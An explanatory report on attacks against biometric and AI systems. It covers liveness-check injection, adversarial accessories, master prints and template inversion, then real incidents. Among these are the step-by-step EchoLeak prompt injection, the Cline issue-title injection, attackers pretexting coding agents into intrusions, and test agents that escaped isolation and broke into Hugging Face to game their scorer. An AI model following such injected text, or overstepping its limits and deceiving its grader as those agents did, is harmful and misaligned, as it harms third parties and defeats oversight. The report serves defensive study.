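A liveness check is meant to confirm that a living person is in front of the camera. Carta and colleagues attacked such checks in a series of experiments. In 2021, they examined video calls in which the user must respond to challenges. In 2022, they injected video into a service that compared the user's face with a passport, and in 2023 they showed that injection could also defeat leading presentation attack detectors.

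Brown (2023) writes in *Video Injection Attacks* that the 2022 attacks were relatively easy and used material from video calls and social media. The attacker could overlay the victim's face on their own and respond to prompts in real time. Such a demonstration proves that the attack is possible, but a bank can't use it to calculate how often the attack would succeed against its own product.

*Seeing is Living?* (2022) covered more of the market, using a framework that automatically tested liveness services from leading cloud providers. Most had no deepfake detection. Those that did could behave oddly, for example by catching a high-quality deepfake but accepting a poor one, possibly because a detector trained on the traces of good deepfakes doesn't recognise the cruder traces of bad ones. The study also found that protection varied between demographic groups, such as genders and races, so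 an attacker could choose victims from the group that a service protected worst. Proof-of-concept attacks on apps that relied on these services succeeded. The results are four years old, though, and both deepfakes and detectors have changed since.

Random challenges are a defence against prepared recordings. If a service asks for five gestures in random order, there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders. A recording with one fixed order has a 1 in 120 chance of matching, or about 2.5% if the attacker gets three attempts. The ISO/IEC draft therefore recommends large numbers of combinations, and it requires the server to choose the order so that an attacker can't change it on the phone.

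A live face swap makes this calculation irrelevant, because the attacker performs whatever gesture the service requests. The challenge then helps only if the gesture disrupts the fake image, for instance by making the software draw the victim's face over a passing hand. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested this in 108 live sessions with six people, 24 impersonated identities and two face-swap programs. A single public photo of the victim and a consumer graphics card were enough to run the attack. Some gestures gave little or no benefit over passive detection, and many commercial services choose their gestures by intuition. Six people and two programs are too few to establish which gestures will work against future face-swap software.

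### CEN/TS 18099 and the draft ISO/IEC 25456

CEN published CEN/TS 18099, its specification for testing injection attack detection, in November 2024. It separates defences against the attack method, which is how the picture reaches the system, from defences against the attack instrument, which is the picture itself. A check for software that poses as a camera covers only the method, and a deepfake detector covers only the instrument. The ISO/IEC draft, which builds on the European text, recommends using both kinds of defence so that an attacker has to get past each of them.

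The laboratory attacks the product in two phases. In the identification phase, it looks for an attack that works once. In the exploitation phase, it tries to reproduce that attack under normal operating conditions. There are three levels of testing. The draft of April 2025 gives these minimum requirements, which may differ from the European ones:

| Level | Kinds of instrument | Methods | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
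| Basic | None; the developer declares conformity | None | Self-assessment, or 2 to 3 days at a test centre |
| Substantial | 10 | 2 | 25 person-days |
| High | 15 | 3 | 30 person-days |

If an attack can be reproduced, the laboratory scores its difficulty in two phases, development and repetition. In each phase, it awards points for time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment, access to the product, access to the victim's biometric trait, and human supervision. For example, an expert might need three weeks to develop an attack with public information and ordinary equipment, after which a moderately skilled person could repeat it in an afternoon. Under the draft's scheme, the laboratory would give development 6 points for time and 5 for expertise, and repetition 3 and 2. The total is 16, which makes the attack "basic" (10 to 19 points). A "substantial" attack has 30 to 39 points and a "high"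 one at least 40.

A product fails if any reproducible attack scores at or below the level for which it is being tested. At the substantial level, a product fails if such an attack scores 39 points, but the laboratory records a 40-point attack only as a residual risk. The product must also accept genuine users about as often as its developer claims, since a system that rejected everybody would resist every attack. The draft requires at least 300 genuine transactions and recommends that the product reject no more than 15% of them, which is more lenient than the 5% limit in Homeland Security's 2025 tests.

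This procedure is much closer to an adaptive test than NIST's collection of stored fakes is. The laboratory can look for a weakness in one particular product, and a single reproducible success matters more than an average. But the result depends on the testers' skill, so another laboratory might find an attack that the first one missed. Buyers also have no error rate like APCER for comparing two products that passed.

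A passing result also goes out of date. In Biometric Update's sponsored article *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), David Yambay of the test laboratory iBeta says that an attack's score may fall as technology advances. If new software saves the attacker several weeks of expert work, an attack that scored above the limit can drop below it even if the product hasn't changed.

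CEN/TS 18099 is provisional. CEN initially limited its validity to three years and planned to ask its members after two years whether to make it a full European standard. The international version, ISO/IEC 25456, began as a proposal in October 2024. In June 2026, ISO still listed it as a working draft whose comment period had closed, and iBeta expected publication in 2027. Experts at the European Association for Biometrics were also discussing a minimum list of injection methods that every laboratory would have to consider. In July 2026, CEN/TS 18099 was the only formal specification of its kind in use.

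### Checking the camera

The simplest check for a false camera reads the device's reported name. Husseini and Dugelay, in *Towards Secure Authentication*, call this check highly vulnerable because an attacker can change the name. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) proposes a more elaborate detector for prepared videos and live face swaps sent through camera software. Such checks can stop common tools, but the attacker controls the device that supplies the evidence, which is an old problem in security.

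Husseini and Dugelay looked for evidence of injection in the picture instead. Videos from the internet have usually been compressed, which leaves faint traces. If a service could get uncompressed pictures directly from the camera, any sign of compression would suggest injection. They trained a classifier to distinguish compressed from uncompressed video. On a separate collection, it achieved an AUC of 0.98 for H.264, a common compression format, and 0.97 for a format absent from its training data.

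With H.264 video at the highest quality setting, however, the AUC was 0.498, no better than guessing. An attacker could therefore evade this detector by avoiding strong compression. If the test had equal numbers of compressed and uncompressed frames, the reported precision implies that the classifier wrongly flagged about 15% of the uncompressed ones. A service could reduce these false alarms by combining many frames or raising the threshold. The experiment used general video clips rather than injection attacks on a face verification service, so it supports the idea but doesn't show how well a finished product would work.

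Signed capture is a stronger defence, and it doesn't need a model to decide whether the face looks real. The camera uses a secret key to sign each picture together with a random number that the server has just sent. The server checks the signature and rejects anything altered in transit. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying a picture that the camera signed earlier.

Husseini and Dugelay consider signing in the hardware the ideal solution, but camera makers, operating-system developers and biometric companies would have to cooperate, which they haven't yet done. The experts at the European Association for Biometrics similarly think proof of origin from the camera's own software is technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon. A signature also proves only that a camera took the picture, so if an attacker holds a tablet in front of a signing camera, the camera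 will sign a picture of the tablet. Signed capture thus pushes attackers back to presentation attacks, and the bank needs good screen detection again.

The European specification includes no evaluation of how developers implement cryptographic mechanisms. A product can pass without a signing camera, and if it has one, the laboratory needs another method to assess the cryptography.

Carta and colleagues concluded in 2022 that an attacker can bypass any protection on a phone they control. They wanted the main countermeasures on the server, supplemented by a secure channel between the camera and the phone's operating system. Brown objects that this would be expensive and inconvenient for users. He argues that a service should first verify that the phone belongs to the customer, which would make complex liveness checks unnecessary. His employer, Prove, sells this kind of phone verification. The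 check would stop a fraudster who uses their own phone to impersonate a stranger, but not a relative or thief who has the customer's phone. It is therefore useful as an additional barrier, but doesn't justify dropping the others.

### Glasses and masks that mislead a face matcher

An attacker can also use the camera normally and exploit what the matcher has learned. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed patterned glasses frames that made a face-recognition network mistake one person for another. They knew the network's parameters and used its gradient to calculate the pattern, as in other white-box attacks. They optimised the pattern over several photographs of the wearer so that it would still work when the wearer's pose changed slightly, and they favoured smooth patterns in colours a printer could reproduce.

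One of the men passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of the pictures, and another passed as the actor Clive Owen in about 16%. The network in these two tests had to choose among only ten people, which makes impersonation easier than matching one particular template at a bank's strict threshold.

*Adversarial Mask* (Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues, 2022) tested a fabric face mask printed with a pattern meant to conceal the wearer's identity, using a camera set up like a surveillance system. To a guard, it would look like an ordinary colourful mask. The system identified only 3.34% of the people who wore it, compared with at least 83.34% of those who wore other masks. The same pattern worked for different people, and in digital tests it also worked against other face-recognition models.

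A presentation attack detector may not help against such accessories, because the person in front of the camera is alive, with real skin and depth. An operator can ask people to take off their glasses and masks at a border gate, but this doesn't work with a surveillance camera in the street.

### Fingerprints and faces that match many people

A master print is a fingerprint, real or artificial, that matches many different people. Phones are a natural target because their small sensors capture only part of a finger, and because they store several partial prints and accept a match with any of them.

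Roy, Memon and Ross (2017), in *MasterPrint*, estimated that an attacker with five attempts could match between 26% and 65% of users, depending on how many partial prints the system stored for each. Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMasterPrints*, then generated complete images by training a neural network to draw fingerprints and using an evolutionary search to find drawings that matched as many people as possible. The table compares their best results with the success rate of a random stranger's print, assuming that each user has 12 partial prints and that matches are independent.

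| False match rate per comparison | Users matched by a random print | Users matched by the best master print |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.12% | About 1% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 23% |
| 1% | 11.4% | 77% |

At the middle setting, the master print does about 19 times as well as a random one. This advantage remains at the strictest setting, but the absolute risk falls to about one user in 100. The researchers fed digital images to the matcher, so a real attacker would still have to make a fake finger that the sensor accepts or inject the image behind the sensor.

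A master face applies the same idea to faces. Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021), in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, found that for each of three face-recognition systems, fewer than ten generated faces could together match over 40% of the people in a well-known photo collection. For comparison, at a false match rate of 0.1%, the faces of nine random strangers would together match less than 1%.

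In *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks and Its Relation to the Capacity of Face Representations*, Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022) disputed how widely master face attacks apply. They objected that earlier work had used older models and small test collections. When they tested six modern models on larger collections, a master face made for one model did about as well against another as an ordinary stranger's face.

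Terhörst and colleagues expect future systems to be less vulnerable, based on a theoretical argument from geometry. A template is a point in a space with many dimensions, and the matcher accepts any new sample close enough to it. One face can therefore match many people only if their templates are close together. A better matcher spreads different people's templates further apart, which leaves fewer clusters to exploit.

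The later study is more convincing about modern matchers that the attacker can't examine. It doesn't rule out master faces against a matcher that the attacker owns or can query at length, for example one sold as a software package. A secret or customised model makes such an attack harder to prepare, but a bank shouldn't rely on secrecy alone.

### Reconstructing a face from a stolen template

Mai, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*, trained a neural network to turn face templates back into faces, which developers sometimes assumed nobody could do. A template is a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that looks meaningless to a person. To train the network, they didn't need to know the recognition model's parameters. They only needed to run many faces through the model and collect the resulting templates.

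They then tested the reconstructed faces at a false match rate of 0.1%. The reconstructions matched the photograph used to create the stolen template 95.20% of the time and a different photograph of the same person 58.05% of the time. The lower figure better indicates whether a thief could use the template against another service, where the victim enrolled with another picture. In *Template Inversion Attack against Face Recognition Systems using 3D Face Reconstruction*, Shahreza and Marcel (2023) also showed reconstructed faces to a camera as printed photos and on a screen.

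An attacker usually needs an ordinary database breach to get the template. The breach may not be worth the effort if the victim's photograph is on the internet, but a database can reveal thousands of faces at once, including those of people who have never published a picture.

Template protection limits this damage. In a simple version, the operator multiplies each template x by a secret rotation matrix R and stores only Rx. A new sample y goes through the same rotation. Since rotating both lists doesn't change the angle between them,

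(Rx)·(Ry) = x·y

and the matcher gives the same score as before. After a breach, the operator can choose a new rotation and cancel the old templates. But a thief who also steals R can reverse the rotation exactly, so the operator has to guard it like any other secret key.

An operator can instead discard information, for example by storing only whether each rotated number is positive or negative. This prevents anyone from recovering the exact template, but an attacker only needs a reconstruction similar enough for the matcher to accept. Discarding more information makes such a reconstruction harder, but usually makes genuine matching less accurate too. Encryption that lets the server compare templates without decrypting them avoids this trade-off, but it slows comparisons and adds another key to protect.

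### Which defences are ordinary security engineering

Limits on failed attempts, the oldest defence in this group, stop an attacker from trying ten master faces on one account, but not from trying one master face on each of 10,000 accounts. The operator therefore also has to watch for many attempts from one device or network, as with stolen passwords.

| Defence | What it makes harder | What it leaves open | Ordinary security engineering? |
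|---|---|---|---|
| Checks for false cameras and altered phones | Common injection methods | Methods that the check doesn't recognise | Mostly |
| Signed capture | Replacing data behind the camera | Fakes shown to the camera | Yes |
| Random challenges | Prepared recordings | Live face swaps | Partly; a model must judge the response |
| Deepfake detection | Altered and artificial faces | Genuine recordings and unfamiliar software | No |
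| Protected and revocable templates | Using a stolen database | Faces copied from photographs | Mostly, but matching must stay accurate |
| Limits on attempts | Repeated guesses | A few guesses on each of many accounts | Yes |

### Overlap with adversarial examples

Patterned glasses and masks are adversarial examples in the full sense. Master prints and master faces are related to the single patterns that cause errors in many images, but the attacker doesn't need to start from a genuine picture or keep the change small. A master print exploits the tolerance that every matcher needs, so a matcher with hand-written rules could in principle have the same weakness.

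Injection can make adversarial examples more practical because the attacker controls every pixel, as in a laboratory test on CIFAR-10, and doesn't need a pattern that still works after printing. *Seeing is Living?* found that adversarial training made deepfakes better at getting past liveness services. However, a black-box attacker may need hundreds of queries and a bank may allow only five, so the attacker would have to practise on a substitute model or their own account.

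Replaying a stolen video doesn't require a model to misidentify the face. The video shows the real customer, so even a perfect matcher would accept it. Adversarial training therefore can't help, but a signature from the camera can help establish where and when the video was taken.

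## Incident reports

Incident reports can show which attacks criminals use, unlike experiments, in which researchers choose the attacks. The reports come from victims, police, security companies and journalists, who each see only part of a case. In well-documented cases, AI has been the target, the attacker's tool, or an agent that attacked without being told to. Nearly all of these attacks relied mainly on conventional steps.

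### Phishing pages that confused a detector

At a research seminar in July 2022, people from industry told academics that "real attackers guess". In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) checked this claim against the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. They found no evidence there of a real incident that involved adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

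*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* also uses data from a security company's deep-learning detector of phishing websites, the fake pages that criminals use to collect passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 samples, so human experts had to sort them. The vast majority differed from everything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that security specialists have known for decades. The paper comes with screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

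The entry point was a web page, which anyone can publish, and nothing suggests that the attackers knew how the detector worked. The AI-specific step was making the page look different enough that the model couldn't classify it with confidence. The rest was ordinary phishing, and the last defence was an expert looking at the page. The data cover pages rather than victims, so they don't show how many passwords the criminals collected.

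The sample is also limited to pages that left the detector unsure. A page optimised with gradients might have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, in which case the experts would never have seen it. Apruzzese and colleagues admit on their last slide about the question that they cannot prove the answer yet.

Their explanation is that attackers pick the cheapest method that works. They looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal might well prefer the faster team's method, because a few hundred extra queries may cost less than days of work.

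Real systems also reveal less to an attacker than laboratory models do. Facebook's spam detection had several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques, and it didn't return decisions instantly. An attacker had to get past every layer and couldn't easily tell which one had blocked an attempt. Yet of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave the cost of an attack in money.

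*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the finding for network intrusion detectors. It argues that outsiders can neither see a detector's gradients nor query it, and that the most practical attack is to make simple, blind changes to the traffic. Its information on real incidents comes from Apruzzese and colleagues rather than a new search, so it adds little evidence about what attackers have done since 2022.

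### EchoLeak and other flaws that researchers found

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that one email could make it leak confidential data, a flaw they named EchoLeak. The attacker in Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, can send an email to the company but can't use its Copilot and has no help from inside. He does need to know a good deal about Copilot's filters, because the attack has to get past several of them:

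1. The attacker sends an email worded like a normal request to a colleague, so the classifier that looks for prompt injections lets it through.
2. An employee later asks Copilot about something confidential. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, and the model follows the instructions in it.
3. The model's answer includes a link to an image, with the confidential data hidden in the address. A filter should have removed the link but didn't recognise its format.
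4. The employee's software loads the image automatically and so sends the data out. It goes through a Microsoft service that the security rules trusted.

The attack is specific to AI only up to the point where the model writes the link. The faults that let the data out are ordinary ones in a link filter and in the rules for loading images, so Microsoft could fix them without solving prompt injection. It fixed them on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the flaw became public, and customers didn't have to do anything.

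EchoLeak caused no confirmed harm, and Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system, but they write that the early repair prevented harm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both scores measure what an attacker could do, not the harm that occurred.

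ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's research agent, could let an attacker take data from a user's Gmail inbox. Researchers reported it in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Again, there was no sign of a campaign against real users. But the data would have left from the provider's servers, so the victim's security software might have recorded nothing. The absence of known victims is therefore weaker evidence that no one was attacked than it would be for malware on an office computer.

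Repairs can also take much longer. The Hacker News describes CoSnitch, a group of flaws in the consumer version of Copilot that researchers reported to Microsoft in December 2025. Microsoft patched them on 18 August 2026, more than eight months later. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws in the meantime.

### The altered Cline package

The best-documented case in which someone other than a researcher seems to have exploited a prompt injection dates from February 2026. The target was Cline, an AI coding assistant that programmers install from npm, a public registry of software packages. According to the company's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), it had set up Anthropic's Claude to sort the fault reports that users post on its public project page. Anyone could post a report, and Claude could run commands on the machine that processed it.

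An attacker therefore only had to put an instruction in the title of a report, and could learn almost everything he needed from the project's public settings. If Claude followed the instruction, the attacker could run his own commands, but with very limited permissions. The remaining steps were conventional. The sorting program shared temporary storage with the program that built Cline's nightly releases, so the attacker could plant files there, wait for the release program to use them and steal the credentials for publishing new versions.

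Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw on 1 January. Cline didn't act until he made it public on 9 February, and then removed the vulnerable programs within 30 minutes. But while replacing its credentials, it deleted the wrong npm token, so the exposed one stayed valid. On 17 February somebody used that token to publish an altered version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. Cline revoked the token and published a clean version about eight hours later.

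It is less certain that the thief got the token through a prompt injection. Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done and confirms that the token was misused, but Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan disclosed it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* lists a series of test reports on Cline's page from 31 January, more than a week before the disclosure, and attributes them to the attacker. The AI Incident Database's record of the case includes Khan's statement that he tested only on a copy of the project. Together, these accounts make the injection the most likely route and suggest that someone other than Khan had found the flaw before it was public.

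LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. The number of developer machines affected may be lower than the title implies, because one machine can download a package repeatedly and some downloads may come from automated systems. The direct harm was small: OpenClaw is a legitimate program, Cline found no malicious code, and nobody's data leaked. But OpenClaw has full access to the computer it runs on, and the same token could have delivered something much worse. The attacker's motive remains unknown, so calling this a crime for profit would be a guess.

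### Injected instructions on the open web

Some website owners already hide instructions for AI systems in their pages. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injected instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. Most of the instructions followed a few templates, and about 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as code comments.

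Many of the instructions weren't attacks in the usual sense. Some told AI systems to leave the site's content alone or tried to expose automated visitors. Others aimed to disrupt a model or make it praise somebody, including in systems that sort job applications. In 5,200 experiments on 13 models, smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when given the page as plain text. Models followed them less often when the input included the page's structure.

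Google did a similar search in 2026, and many of the first hits were research papers, blog posts and security articles that quoted prompt injections to explain them. SecurityWeek reports that Google used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false positives. Some of the remaining pages contained instructions for a visitor's AI assistant to delete all the files on the computer. Google considers these instructions unlikely to work and attributes most of what it found to individual authors' experiments or pranks, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*.

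Criminals are taking an interest, though. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) summarises a report by the security company Zscaler on two active campaigns in which hidden instructions on malicious websites made AI agents trust fake sites and make unauthorised payments. The summary mentions financial losses but gives no amount and names no victim. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks, which is good evidence of intent but not of success.

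### Copying Claude through false accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of training their own models on the answers of its model Claude. They had allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges:

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted to copy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |
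| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and the coordination of tools |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three, but it accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges, while MiniMax accounted for almost 80%.

The companies needed only black-box access through the ordinary customer interface. The AI-specific step was training on the answers. Their main problem was conventional. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so they went through resellers that spread the requests over many accounts and mixed them with other customers' requests. Each account averaged only about 670 exchanges, which might not look suspicious by itself. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic closed.

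Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, payment methods and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected almost half its requests to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic has since added detectors and stricter checks on new accounts, but it doesn't claim to have stopped the practice.

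Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Anthropic also competes with the three companies, and in the same post it uses the case to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers. This makes the copying credible, though OpenAI has the same commercial interest.

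It is unclear how much harm this did. Anthropic warns that the copies may lack its safeguards and could help authoritarian governments, but it doesn't give a case in which this happened or an estimate of lost income. The legal boundary is also unclear, since distillation has legitimate uses too, and Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. Using false accounts is easier to judge than the training itself.

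### A tax fraud with a false camera

The clearest case of financial harm involves a biometric system. From 2018, two people in China fooled the face-recognition check of a government tax service. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that they had bought high-definition photographs and personal information on an online black market. According to *Camera hijack attack on facial recognition system*, a copy of a case study in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, they generated a video of the victim's face and used a virtual camera app to feed it to the service. Once the system accepted the face, they sent invoices to supposed clients in the name of a shell company.

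This was a biometric injection attack. In the only AI-specific step, the fraudsters got a recognition model to accept a video made from a photograph. Nothing suggests that they knew the model's parameters, and they could do the rest with stolen data, a manipulated phone and a fake company. A check for false cameras might have stopped them. The scheme continued until the authorities caught them.

Accounts differ on what the reported sum measures. The South China Morning Post values the fake invoices at US$76.2 million, while AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, states that the two people "were able to fraudulently collect $77 million". The value of a fake invoice isn't the amount the fraudster gains from it, so if the newspaper is right, the fraudsters' profit and the lost tax were probably both much smaller.

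AVID also labels the case "Adversarial Example", which is true only in a loose sense because the video was meant to look like the victim, not to exploit a quirk of the model. A count based on labels would include this case as an adversarial example in the wild, while Apruzzese and colleagues, who looked for gradient-based attacks, found none.

Reports of deepfake fraud often mix attacks on biometric systems with attacks that deceive people. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about US$25 million after a video meeting with deepfakes of his colleagues. No biometric system was involved, so a liveness check or a better face matcher would not have helped. A rule requiring confirmation of large payments through another channel might have prevented the loss. Both this case and the tax fraud are AI-enabled fraud, but only the tax fraud is evidence about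 the security of biometric systems.

### Intruders who used AI as a tool

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic believed the group was working for the Chinese state. The AI-specific step was deceiving the attackers' own tool: the operators told the model that it was helping a legitimate security company with defensive tests. The agent then attacked the victims with conventional methods, such as scanning for weaknesses and trying stolen credentials, mostly using freely available software. Anthropic closed the accounts and notified the affected organisations.

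Anthropic's most quoted claim was that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people making only a few decisions. Outside security specialists doubted it. Anthropic hadn't published the usual technical traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that would have let other defenders check its report. The percentage is also hard to interpret. If an agent scans 1,000 computers and a person chooses which one to attack, the agent has carried out almost all the steps, but the choice may matter more than the scanning. Anthropic itself reported that Claude sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

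Reports from 2026 describe less experienced attackers. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a beginner who broke into 14 companies with two commercial coding agents, despite serious flaws in his own work. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that one operator automated more than 100 attacks, compromised 27 organisations and stole over 600,000 card records. If these accounts are accurate, the harm is much larger than in any of the prompt-injection cases. They don't show how many victims the same people would have reached with ordinary hacking software, so it is unclear how much of the damage was due to AI.

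The pretext from 2025 still seems to work, at least partly. Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* covers findings from October 2026 by the security company Straiker. The attackers allegedly told the models that they were an authorised team testing the banks' defences. When a model refused, they switched to prewritten attack code. Straiker found a database with thousands of records, including passwords and account details. The figure of 400 refers to financial organisations targeted, not breached, and nobody has independently verified the findings for all of them. Anthropic cancelled the stolen credential the attackers had used to access Claude.

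Official confirmation of such cases is still rare. According to Noticia's *В Испании расследуют первую атаку ИИ на персональные данные*, Spain's data protection agency has received its first notice of a breach carried out by an AI agent. The agent logged in with valid credentials, then looked for weaknesses inside the application, which allowed it to open invoices and change personal data. The agency stressed that this was the affected organisation's account, which it still had to check.

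### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, although no person had told them to. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, with weaker safeguards than in its public products. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they got around both restrictions.

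Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

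The agents broke in by conventional means. One found Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet, and others then exploited previously unknown flaws in the company's software. The agents had no inside knowledge of Hugging Face and didn't need to fool any of its models. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took complete control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Separately, they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

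Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the test's automatic scorer, and less to steal solutions. Many agents had received impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents soon found a way to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks. They then inferred from a published paper that the scorer would also check how they had got the answers, and looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't contain this check, so the effort couldn't have improved their results.

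The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task, yet over 90% of those active on the board during the main phase joined in. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The message resembled indirect prompt injection, except that no human attacker had written it.

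Nobody stopped the attack at its height, and activity fell on 12 and 13 July largely because many of the agents' runs had ended and the break-in had revealed nothing useful about the scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company linked its agents to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI could have noticed earlier, because one of its teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. But the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know what that behaviour meant.

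This is the best-documented case of its kind, because OpenAI published its own findings and let outsiders see over a thousand transcripts. But the three outside researchers spent a total of only six days at the company, which could remove non-public information from their report, and they didn't investigate how the behaviour had arisen in training. According to The Decoder, METR now wants independent investigators to be able to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

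Other developers have since reported similar events. The National's *AI 'less safe' for keeping secrets than most people assume* (2026) reports that Meta admitted one of its models had hacked into three companies, and that Google admitted Gemini had left its test environment and got into three more. OpenAI's research agents also posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on public image-hosting sites. In an earlier case, an OpenAI research agent bypassed the blocks meant to stop it and accessed Australian government data. Mohammed Aboul-Magd of the technology company SandboxAQ told the newspaper that months passed before anyone noticed.

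### How complete the record is

Victims often don't know that someone has attacked a model. A spam filter that lets a message through doesn't record an incident, and a company whose assistant leaks a file may see nothing unusual in its logs. Victims who do know may prefer not to report it. European law requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal data, which helps explain why Spain's regulator heard about the AI agent. Organisations have no comparable general duty to report that someone has fooled a malware detector or copied a model.

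Other records overstate the number of attacks because they include demonstrations. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) concerns flaws that Capsule Security found in AI products from Microsoft and Salesforce, which both companies patched. The partly AI-written entry classes the case as direct harm and states that attackers exploited the flaws in practice, but its summary mentions only Capsule Security's discovery.

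ATLAS also lists tests alongside crimes such as the Chinese tax fraud, so counting its entries would overstate the number of crimes. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* reports that MITRE accepted a case study from iProov's own testers, who had replaced a phone's camera feed to defeat an identity check. The method is real and worth cataloguing, but the case involved no criminal or victim.

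Vendors' statistics are the weakest part of the record. In 2025, iProov, which sells protection against fake faces, reported that face-swap attacks had risen by 300% in a year. That could mean from 10 to 40 or from 10,000 to 40,000. Even with the starting number, a reader couldn't tell whether attacks had become more common without knowing how many customers the vendor had in each year and whether its detection had improved. If a vendor doubles its customers and detects twice as large a share of attacks, its count rises by 300% even if each customer faces as many attacks as before.

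With these problems in mind, the attack classes compare as follows:

| Attack class | Best-documented case | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion of a classifier | Phishing pages of July 2022 | Criminals do it with simple tricks; no confirmed case with gradients |
| Poisoning of training data | Microsoft's chatbot Tay (2016), which users taught to post abuse | Embarrassment for the company; almost nothing else |
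| Model extraction | Copying of Claude through false accounts | Credible, but only from the companies affected; loss unknown |
| Membership inference | None | None outside research |
| Indirect prompt injection | Cline | One probable case with little damage; payment fraud reported without amounts |
| Biometric injection | Chinese tax fraud | Confirmed and large, though the total is uncertain |
| AI-enabled intrusion | Theft of card records from 27 organisations | Many victims reported, mostly by security companies and the press |
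| Intrusion by an uninstructed agent | Hugging Face | Confirmed by the developer and examined by outsiders |

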